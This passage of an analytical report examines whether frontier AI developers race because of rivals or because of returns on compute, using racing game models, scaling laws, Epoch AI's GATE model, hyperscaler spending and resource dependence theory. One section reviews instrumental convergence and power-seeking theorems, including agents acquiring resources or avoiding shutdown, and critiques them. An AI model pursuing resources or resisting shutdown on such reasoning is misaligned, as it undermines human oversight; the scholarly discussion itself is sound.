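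### Whether the rival is the reason

Two developers in a model can both race without either doing so because of the other. The profit function above gives a surprising result when we apply the test from the start of the report and remove a developer's rivals.

If the rival's capability stays fixed forever, racing instead of pacing still adds 0.15 a year to the growth of the remaining developer's profit, so the developer races when the hazard rate is below 0.15 and paces when it is higher. Racing stops being an equilibrium for two developers at the same rate. At 0.05, the developer would race with or without a rival. At 0.12, it would race alone, but two developers might both pace. So when capabilities are visible, removing the rival never slows a developer down in this example, and in the middle range of hazard rates it can remove a reason for restraint.

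In the formula, a rival's progress shrinks a developer's profit but doesn't change the percentage the developer gains from each further unit of its own capability. The developer therefore has less to protect and no stronger reason to advance. But rivalry makes joint racing less rewarding because each developer's gains come partly at the other's expense, so two developers would want to pace at hazard rates that a lone developer would accept. In terms of Richardson's equation, most of the racing here comes from g, a developer's own reasons to build.

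Under other profit functions, the rival's position matters more. In one example from *Racing to Ruin*, developers compete for shares of a market that grows as their technology advances, while the hazard rate also rises. With one set of values, a developer whose rival is stuck at the starting point stops after 1.9 years of full-speed development, while two developers who are level can continue for 3.5 years. This is because a small advance takes many customers from a level rival, whereas a developer far ahead already has most of them.

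So the conclusion depends on whether a stronger model mainly makes an AI company's product more useful or mainly wins customers from competitors. A developer that believes it mainly makes the product more useful would build stronger models quickly even if it had no competitors. Neither paper estimates from data which effect is larger.

### Launching for fear of being second

Fear of coming second has its starkest effect at the end of a race, when someone has to decide whether to launch. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers two countries that are each able to deploy AGI. Launching costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the country that launched second gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D, whoever launched. The expected payoffs are

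leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss does not affect its choice between the two. Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter either country from launching.

Suppose that π is a half, I is 10, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is better than following when V is above 20, but launching has a positive expected value only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the suicide region. If V is 60, the leader can expect to lose 30 and the follower to lose 50, so each country would rather launch. Doubling D to 200 leaves the lower limit at 20 but raises the upper limit to 220, so a greater danger widens the range in which countries launch against their own interest.

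This result depends on comparing launching only with the follower's payoff, which is what a country gets after the other has launched. The model leaves out the outcome in which neither country launches. Suppose that outcome is worth zero and a country thinks its rival will launch with probability q if it waits. With V at 60 and D at 100, waiting has an expected payoff of −50q, so launching is better only if q is above 60%. With D at 200, q has to be above 80%. The size of the catastrophe now matters a good deal, and launching is better only if the country is fairly sure that its rival is about to launch.

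Tan answers that his model begins when the race is already under way, with the rival's acceleration as the default. He contrasts this with the game from Abraham and colleagues at RAND, in which both players can settle on restraint if disaster would be bad enough. But much of the disagreement between the two sides of that debate is about whether a rival can be persuaded to wait, and Tan's model assumes that it can't rather than showing it. The suicide region describes what happens to countries that have given up on stopping each other, but it gives little reason to think they must give up.

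Tan also considers a country that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it puts the rival's chance of success at 40% and its own at 50%, launching first appears to prevent an expected loss of 10, and the value of V at which it would launch falls from 20 to zero. It would launch even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from launching. Here, a greater fear of catastrophe makes a country more eager to go first. Tan sees the same reasoning in the public statements of several AI company leaders, who have justified taking part in the race by saying they would be more careful than their rivals.

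Tan's remedies change the countries' payoffs. In the example, promising the follower about 45% of the value of a safe AGI would remove the suicide region and delay a launch until it was worthwhile for the two countries together. Tan expects monitoring alone to do less. It would calm both sides while neither was close to a launch, but a country that saw its rival about to launch might rush out an unsafe AGI of its own.

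### Dividing the speed between causes

Gan, whose three developers take 18 months when they race and 69 under a common rule on research, also gives a formula for the causes of that speed. Let V now be the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A racing developer stops speeding up when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ is how strongly an early finish affects who wins it. Under the common rule they stop when V = r.

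A racing developer's 8.3 points have three parts. Discounting adds r, or 0.25 points. The hazard externality, which is the danger a developer creates but doesn't take into account, adds (N − 1)r, or 0.5. The contest for the prize adds κ(N − 1)π, or 7.5. That last figure does not assume an extreme contest. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against one rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time.

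The share of the extra disaster risk attributed to the contest depends on how dangerous the race is and on the order in which Gan removes the causes. The table gives this share for two levels of danger.

| | 75% chance of disaster when racing | 25% chance of disaster when racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Contest removed first** | 91% | 69% |
| **Contest removed after the hazard externality** | 39% | 20% |
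| **Average of the two** | 65% | 44% |

The 25% figure is the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. At 25%, the hazard externality explains more of the difference, on average, than the contest does. If the chance of disaster falls to 15%, the contest explains only 35% of the difference, even when Gan removes it first. At about 11.8%, the contest explains none of it, because discounting and the hazard externality are enough to produce the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, but he expects the risk from a full-speed race to be higher than these general estimates.

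In the model, both the contest and the externality would disappear if every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately. All developers would work from the same frontier, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's AI equally, so each would weigh all of the added danger against its own wish for earlier profits. Developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule.

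Gan calls this open source in its ideal form, and real releases fall well short of it. Developers get a head start by delaying publication, and they keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read the findings, which is a serious problem because publication that slowed three American companies might speed up a Chinese one. The result also assumes that developers gain nothing from a better AI system except finishing sooner. A company that published everything could still want to build quickly because its customers would pay for the next model.

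### What the contest's share measures

Gan sets κ to account for the speed that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain, so the contest's share is partly a remainder rather than a measurement. In his equation, each of the three developers acts as if finishing a month sooner were worth a third of 8.25 points, or 2.75% of everything it stands to gain. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points of this and the contest 2.5, but any equally strong reason to finish early could replace the contest. Developers would race equally fast without a contest if they discounted the future at 33% a year instead of 3%, or if income from customers made each month's progress worth an extra 2.5%.

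Why developers hurry matters for policy, even though the speed is the same either way. If they hurry for their own income, a common rule that served their joint interests would still leave 3.1% of compute for research and a 33% chance of disaster. If they hurry to beat each other, such a rule would leave 0.06% for research and a 6% chance of disaster. An agreement can remove the wish to beat a rival much more easily than the wish to earn money soon.

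Gan tests the split by changing his inputs one at a time. When the contest is removed first, its share stays between 69% and 96%. But most of these tests readjust κ so that developers still choose the assumed amount of research, and therefore can't show whether the contest was strong to begin with. A more informative test leaves κ alone and halves the prize's share of the industry's value. Developers then put only 8% of their compute into research, and the contest's share falls to 86%.

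The calculation also breaks down if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Each month then carries so much danger that speeding up greatly reduces exposure to it, and no value of κ makes putting half their compute into research the developers' best choice. If κ stays at its original value, they race even harder and put 95% of their compute into research. The limits Gan lists include that developers can't change their research share along the way and that the figures are illustrative, not estimated from data. The split is best read as a consistent account of how rivalry could produce a very fast race, and it can't establish that rivalry is producing the present one.

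### Free development and growing compute

All of these models simplify the inputs that matter in a resource explanation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers pay nothing for chips, electricity or staff, even at full speed. If racing used up a fifth of a developer's profit and pacing used up none, joint pacing in the worked example would become the better outcome at a hazard rate of 0.07 instead of 0.10.

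By fixing the top speed, the model also assumes that both developers can always advance by one unit a year and never have to wait for a data centre. If a shortage of chips halved that speed in the example, neither could advance faster than safety, and both would keep pace with it without any agreement. The model explains how developers choose among the speeds available to them, but takes the range of speeds as given.

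Tan's model uses a single launch cost for both countries and assumes that the value of AGI changes over time regardless of what either spends. It doesn't account for a country that can't get enough chips. These simplifications may be reasonable for a decision made just before launch, when most of the spending has already happened. They are less suited to explaining why countries or companies build data centres years beforehand.

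In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whether or not developers race, so halving the share given to research, from 50% to 25%, delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22. This growth also explains how the common rule can work with a research share of just 0.06%. Over 69 months each developer's compute grows nearly 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it at the end is more than the developer's entire stock at the start. If the supply of chips could not keep growing this fast, the slow path would be far slower. Gan also tests a case where compute takes 20 months to double, and the contest's share is still 89% when it is removed first. But he again sets κ so that developers choose the assumed share of research, so the test doesn't measure how far a shortage would have held them back.

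Leaving out income from customers also affects how developers divide their compute. In the split that Gan uses here and in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), 45% goes to serving customers. Gan acknowledges that a developer free to choose would move this compute into safety work, since it earns nothing in the racing model, so he fixes the safety share. A real company that moved this compute into safety work would lose its income from customers and soon have trouble paying for its chips.

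The supply of compute directly affects incentives in another of his models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause while their compute keeps growing. One starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen leader. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it could put far more compute into the attempt. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once that time falls below 6.9 months, after 18.9 months of the pause.

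Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. If both countries also committed to verified safety research, the pause could last 25.5 months. None of these comes near the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The dates depend on assumed national payoffs, and Gan holds the leader's own response time fixed at 12 months. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those exact numbers. The time to catch up shrinks because compute grows, so countries that also limited compute growth could pause for longer.

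## The case from resources: returns on computing power

In Gan's models, compute keeps growing whether or not developers race. The case from resources starts by explaining that growth. In its strongest form, it holds that a developer with no rivals would still expand about as fast as its suppliers allowed. More compute improves AI models by amounts that developers can forecast, customers pay for better models, and each advance in chips or algorithms raises what the next purchase of compute can earn. If AI could do all the work that people are paid to do, much of their pay would go to AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the combined pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year.

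### How models improve with compute

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. The model's average error at this task is its loss. A scaling law describes how loss falls as compute rises:

L = E + kC^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant. E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss is the reducible error. If α is 0.05, doubling compute cuts the reducible error by about 3.4% (2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966). Ten times as much compute cuts it by 11%, and halving the reducible error takes about a million times as much. Each doubling brings the same percentage cut but takes twice as much additional compute as the one before.

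An exponent of 0.05 is close to the 2020 estimate by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. That estimate is now dated because it describes the models, data and training methods of that time. In November 2026, OpenAI published more recent evidence, the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation that pretraining is still worthwhile.

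The data make it hard to argue that developers are pursuing returns that have already disappeared. But they show loss against time, not against compute, so we can't use them to determine how much each extra unit of compute contributed. Better algorithms may have caused much of the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from METR that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

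Pretraining also accounts for only part of the return on computing power. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as correct answers and working code. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his article, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index.

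| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. The o3 model has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so most of their lead must come from what happened after pretraining. Epoch AI finds a similar pattern across the industry. Since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast as before. Neither comparison includes the compute used at each stage, so neither gives a rate of return that a company could use in a budget.

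Developers can also use compute while a model is running, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *GATE* (2025), a paper on Epoch AI's economic model of the same name, draws on earlier estimates that 10 to 100 times as much compute at this stage can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. This substitution works only within limits, and a model much too small for a task will fail however long it runs. A developer pays for training once and can copy the trained model freely, but it pays for reasoning every time a customer asks a question.

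### How much a company without rivals would buy

Let R(C) be the revenue that a company expects from an amount of compute C, and let p be the cost of having one unit of compute for a year. The company's profit is R(C) − pC. Another unit adds R′(C) to revenue and p to costs, so the company should keep buying until

R′(C) = p

The yearly cost p differs from the purchase price. If a chip costs $40,000, loses 30% of its value in a year and ties up money that could earn 10% elsewhere, it costs $16,000 a year before electricity. Investors judge a boom by a similar rule. According to S&P Global (2026), an investment cycle turns when the next investment no longer returns more than it costs to finance.

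The expected revenue from extra capacity depends on the chance that a customer will want it. Suppose a unit costs 1 and earns 4 if a customer wants it. The company should build until the chance of selling the next unit falls to a quarter, even though that last unit will probably stand idle. Silicon Canals reports that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, has said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". A high profit margin would justify that view even if the company had no fear of competitors.

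A scaling law predicts how much loss falls as compute grows, but R′(C) also depends on how much revenue rises as loss falls, and customers don't pay for lower loss as such. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, revenue grows with the square root of compute only if each 1% cut in reducible error brings in about 10% more revenue. This is possible if a small drop in error lets a model finish jobs that it used to fail, but scaling laws don't measure how much more customers will pay for that.

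For illustration, suppose that revenue does grow in this way:

R = A√(SC)

A is the strength of demand, and S is software efficiency, the useful work that algorithms get from each unit of compute. The rule gives C = A²S/(4p²). In the first row below, A is 20 and S and p are both 1. Each later row changes one of these numbers.

| | Compute bought | Spending on compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
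| **Starting point** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Algorithms twice as efficient** | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| **Compute at half the price** | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| **Customers pay twice as much** | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Every change raises spending, although the company has nobody to race, and the same change could raise it at several companies at once.

Better algorithms and cheaper chips have this effect only when customers respond strongly to lower prices. In the example, a 1% fall in the price of AI work leads customers to buy 2% more of it. If they bought the same amount at any price, an algorithm twice as efficient would halve the company's spending on compute. The case from resources therefore holds only if people would give AI much more work if it were cheaper.

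### A world economy with no race in it

GATE applies the same reasoning to the whole world. A single planner divides world output between consumption, compute, research into chips and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner maximizes the total benefit that households get from consumption, discounting future benefits at 5% a year. The model contains no companies, so none of the investment in it can be a response to a rival.

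With the default settings, output is

Y = Z W^0.65 K^0.35

where Z is a constant, K is ordinary capital and W combines all the tasks that make up human work. People can do any task, and "digital workers", which are running copies of AI models, can do those that AI has automated. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. Suppose that people at first do everything, and then unlimited digital workers take over half of the tasks while people move to the other half. W rises 5.8-fold, and output rises 3.1-fold if capital stays the same. The remaining human tasks hold growth back, but the gain is still enormous.

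The share of tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. The paper's default assumption is that full automation needs about 60 billion times the effective compute of the largest training run at the start of 2025, though longer reasoning can make up a factor of about 300. That requirement comes largely from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and the paper's plausible range for it spans eight powers of ten.

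| Setting | Default at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|
| **World output** | $110 trillion a year |
| **Spending on compute** | $200 billion a year |
| **Tasks already automated** | 10% |
| **Improvement in chips per dollar** | 27.5% a year |
| **Improvement in software efficiency** | 70% a year |
| **Compute lost to wear and obsolescence** | 30% a year |

The paper is inconsistent about some of its software settings. For instance, it gives the highest possible software efficiency as 10,000 times the present level in one place and 100,000 times in another.

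Even this planner can't build everything at once, because fast expansion strains the makers of chips and equipment. If x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply its normal cost by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / (8x)

Adding 30%, just enough to replace what wears out, costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding 100% costs 10 times the normal price, and adding 200% costs 39 times. The planner therefore spreads its purchases over several years. We would expect actual spending to climb steadily in the same way even if a buyer had no rival, as long as its suppliers were overstretched.

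### What the planner spends and what companies spend

Epoch AI reported in its announcement of *GATE* (2025) that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much value, because the model's planner is paying to bring automation forward. According to Potlogea and Ho, the best AI investment for 2025 in the model's default version is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Having AI take over half of the world's paid work one year sooner would be worth roughly the same amount.

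To make the result more realistic, they then had the planner see only a tenth of the benefit of research, as a company might when others can copy its ideas. That hardly changed investment for 2025. They also gave the planner a 50% chance of finding that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, which reduced investment to about 15% of world output.

Actual spending was far lower and has risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the capital expenditure of five hyperscalers at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce forecasts capital expenditure of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 for nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese. The company shares in this table use GATE's figure for world output.

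| | Spending a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| **GATE, default, 2025** | $25 trillion | 24% |
| **GATE with both adjustments, 2025** | About $16 trillion | 15% |
| **Five hyperscalers, 2025** | Nearly $0.5 trillion | Under 0.5% |
| **Nine cloud companies, 2026 forecast** | $0.96 trillion | 0.9% |
| **Nine cloud companies, 2027 forecast** | Over $1.5 trillion | 1.4% |

The company figures include some spending unrelated to AI. Silicon Canals cites an estimate by the research firm CreditSights that about 75% of hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 would go to AI. Even so, spending has risen sharply. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, more than the $200 billion that GATE's default assumes for a full year.

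If the returns are anything like those in GATE, rivalry isn't needed to explain why companies spend a trillion dollars, since the returns would justify spending many times more. But the planner in the model would spend some 50 times what companies actually spent in 2025, so the model can't show how much of that actual spending came from returns. Something kept companies far below the planner's level, and without rivals they might have spent even less.

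Potlogea and Ho list several possible explanations, such as expected regulation, doubts about automating physical work and errors in the model that investors can see, but they could not identify the main one. Another obvious candidate is that a real company can be paid much less for running an AI model than the work is worth to its customers. The adjustment for research spillovers leaves this out, because it lowers the value the planner places on research but not on compute.

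Epoch AI does not treat these numbers as forecasts. It called the default level of investment unrealistic when it announced the model, and in its guide it recommends using the model for broad patterns and warns that the quantities are much less reliable. In the default version, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a figure that astonished the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* and that Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. The model's most useful result for explaining AI development is the qualitative one that a buyer with no competitors could still want to build very fast.

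Even that result depends on what the buyer cares about. In Gan's model, developers under a common rule give 0.06% of their compute to research, while GATE's planner puts a quarter of world output into AI, and neither is racing. Gan's model includes the danger of going fast but no income from customers, while GATE includes the value of the work but no danger. A real developer without rivals would have to weigh the danger against the returns, and its speed would depend heavily on how likely it thought a disaster was.

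### How rivals affect the return

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, noted that a market can reach the same result as a planner if it is complete enough and research spillovers are set aside. Such a market has no race, although many sellers compete until the price of AI services falls to their cost. A single seller would buy less compute, because selling more would lower the price it gets from every customer.

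In the earlier example, the single seller buys 100 units of compute, while the planner would buy 400. Two companies selling an identical service would buy 112.5 each. If one of them left the market, the other would cut its purchases by only 11%, but the industry's total would fall by more than half. The resource explanation therefore accounts quite well for one company's behaviour here, but badly for the industry's size.

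Stronger rivalry can push spending above the planner's level. Golub suggests that in markets where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may overinvest early to strengthen their claim to later monopoly profits. The GATE paper acknowledges that its planner can't represent this overinvestment, or a company's decision to delay or rush a release because of competitors.

Rivals also determine how long a new model stays valuable. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to train and sells for a year. A company without rivals earns $1 billion a month from its old model and would earn $1.5 billion a month from the new one, so the new model adds $6 billion. A company with rivals earns only $0.2 billion a month from its old model, because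 free models are as good as that one. Its new model would earn $1.5 billion a month for four months, until free models catch up, and $0.2 billion a month after that. This adds $5.2 billion, which is still more than the training cost.

Both companies train the new model. If the free models caught up in three months, the new model would add only $3.9 billion for the company with rivals, which would no longer train it. If instead the company without rivals earned $1.2 billion a month from its old model, the new one would add only $3.6 billion, and only that company would decide not to train it. An accountant at either company could record an expected return above cost but couldn't tell how much of that return was due to competitors.

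Companies' statements to investors are similarly ambiguous. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's expectation that its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which is the kind of reason the investment rule requires. But Amazon also conceded that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient. A buyer facing GATE's adjustment costs would also prefer to spread it out, unless customers wanted the capacity now or would get it from someone else. Meta expects its Muse models to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. A company with no competitors could wait for that drop in cost before selling its models widely, although it might still want to attract users early.

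Defenders of the resource explanation can reply that many sellers are short of capacity at once. In mid-2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to produce them. Microsoft had an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders that it could not fill for lack of electricity, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. If companies were mainly taking customers from each other, full data centres at one company would mean spare capacity at others. And if a rival disappeared during a shortage, its customers would add to the unmet demand at the remaining companies, giving them more reason to build.

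This is good evidence that sellers expect to use the compute they buy, but weaker evidence about why their customers want it. Some of the largest customers of cloud companies are frontier developers, whose orders may be part of a race, though Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Competition may also keep prices so low that customers order more than they would at prices that covered the full cost. If customers kept ordering about as much after prices rose to that level, the case from resources would be much stronger.

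## The case from resources: pressures to acquire energy, chips and money

A company that expects compute to earn more than it costs has an obvious reason to buy it. There are also arguments that developers would gather chips, energy and money even if nobody could forecast the return. These are based on the usefulness of such resources for almost any goal, the danger of depending on suppliers, the physics of growing systems, or the idea that inventions come in a fixed order.

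### Inputs that help with almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI system would try to acquire resources whatever its final goal, because everything it might do uses matter and energy. The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 account of instrumental convergence. As quoted in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), it holds that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

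Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about artificial agents, so anyone who applies their argument to companies or governments is adding a step of their own. The simplest part of the argument survives that step. Let S be the set of things an agent can do, and let V(S) be the value to the agent of the best of them. If S′ contains everything in S and perhaps more, then

V(S′) ≥ V(S)

because the agent can ignore the new options and do what it would have done before. Extra options that cost nothing can't lower the best result within its reach. This holds for a company as much as for an AI system.

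It also proves very little. The two values may be equal, since a developer that wanted only to write a safety standard might gain nothing from a second data centre. In practice, extra options such as more compute also cost money. If they cost c, the developer gains only when V(S′) − V(S) is greater than c.

The result can fail when somebody else responds to the new options. In a game from RAND, two developers each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and the harm from a disaster is set at 3. If one developer visibly lacks the compute to accelerate, its rival gets 6 by staying at the baseline and only 5 by accelerating alone, so the rival stays at the baseline and both get 6. Once the developer has that compute, each may accelerate for fear that the other will. Both then get 3, so the developer is worse off for having the extra option, even though it was free.

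Thorstad mainly objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI will disempower humanity must also show that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just that they will have some interest in it.

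Several mathematical theorems try to supply the missing support. In a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), a superintelligent agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. It doesn't mind draining a region whose fate is indifferent to it, and it prefers to do so when the resources are worth more to it elsewhere. Thorstad has five objections to theorems of this kind:

- Many prove something weaker than the claim at issue, for instance that agents will keep their options open or avoid shutdown.
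- They treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity, but represent their minds with simple forms of reinforcement learning.
- They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents.
- Some of the threats they describe have easy technical fixes.
- Their agents lack much moral understanding or motivation.

The objection about designers applies even more strongly to companies, because we often know who designed a company and what they wanted. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors, while a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. We can't predict what people will do with these powers from a theorem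 about agents with arbitrary goals.

Even so, Anthropic has been gathering compute on an enormous scale. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, it has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure. Instrumental convergence predicts that a company with an unusual purpose will want the same inputs as its more conventional competitors, but a good return on compute would also lead us to expect this. Ordinary companies also show that the pressure to acquire resources has limits, since many pay spare cash to their shareholders when they run out of good investments, even though the cash might have been useful later.

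Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, defend a more cautious version, in which resources may become valuable to an AI system as a means, depending on the system and its constraints. This also seems about right for a company, whose constraints include laws, lenders and its own staff. A developer therefore has some reason to keep more compute than its present plans require, but the argument provides no way to calculate how much more.

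Scholars of international relations already had a similar argument about states. John Mearsheimer argues that great powers seek more power because they can't be sure of one another's intentions. Since this motive depends on having rivals, in his account a state that had achieved dominance would have little reason to seek more power.

### Inputs that other companies control

Resource dependence theory is about organisations, so it applies directly to AI developers. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation depends more on a supplier when it badly needs the input, when the supplier decides who gets it, and when there are few alternatives. Its managers then try to secure the supply. They may look for other suppliers, produce the input themselves, sign long contracts or give the supplier a stake in the organisation's success.

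OpenAI is a good example. In 2019 it was a research lab that needed money and compute, and Microsoft provided both. BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the big AI partnerships, describes OpenAI's position as contractual dependence, since Microsoft gained rights to its models and a share of its revenue. Anthropic gave Amazon no comparable rights. Anthropic's dependence is more technical, because moving a family of models from one kind of chip to another takes a lot of engineering and may make them run worse.

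OpenAI's terms changed again four days after the comparison appeared. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives Anthropic's minimum payments from an amended November filing. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) gives OpenAI's planned purchases from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

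| | OpenAI with Microsoft | Anthropic with Amazon and Google |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute purchases** | $250 billion planned | At least $110.0 billion from Amazon and $121.3 billion from Google |
| **Supplier's rights to models** | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 | Amazon has no comparable licence |
| **Share of revenue** | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a fixed total | No widely reported share for Amazon |
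| **Other suppliers** | Any cloud allowed, but products normally launch first on Azure | Also buys from Microsoft and SpaceX, among others |

Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google before the April change to its agreement with Microsoft.

Anthropic has tried most of the remedies in the theory. Forlini quotes its warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell their own AI, could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to one of several kinds of chip, so it can use more than one supplier. Under a new programme, Anthropic Direct, partners will provide buildings and power and run data centres for Anthropic, which will lease the computing equipment. According to the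 S-1, the holders of its non-voting shares are also mainly strategic business partners. Its suppliers can therefore own part of the company without gaining much say in how it is run.

Suppliers also depend on the developers they supply. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in a single quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins. 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts the figure for Microsoft's 2026 financial year at $24.1 billion, or roughly 70% of its estimated AI revenue. Microsoft has responded much as the theory would suggest, by investing in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral and, in June, releasing seven AI models of its own. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, also interprets the release as an attempt to rely less on OpenAI.

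### Bills that come due without a rival

Securing a supply of compute can create a new pressure to grow. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $475 billion on future cloud compute and must pay much of that no matter how little it uses. Its customers have made few commitments to Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

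If the $475 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $47.5 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, the payments would take about 70% of revenue before any salaries. The real contracts have different lengths and start dates, but the example shows why a company with commitments this large can't easily stop growing, since it would owe the same amounts even if it had no competitors.

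Outside finance adds to the pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. The debt normally carries 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. A dollar of rent deferred for five years would become $1.56 of debt. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on whether the company meets revenue targets.

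A commitment to pay for compute also changes a developer's daily decisions. Before signing, the developer compares the extra revenue from a chip with its full cost. Once it has signed, it loses money by leaving the chip idle, so it will accept work at prices too low to have justified the purchase. Pausing sales becomes expensive for the same reason. But if demand falls short, the developer can give the spare compute to safety research at little extra cost, so a large commitment doesn't always work against caution.

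Resource dependence theory explains how a developer secures its compute much better than why it wants so much. A company with modest plans would not have to negotiate over hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Most of its dependence thus came from how fast it wanted to develop better models, and why it wanted to move that fast is the question in dispute.

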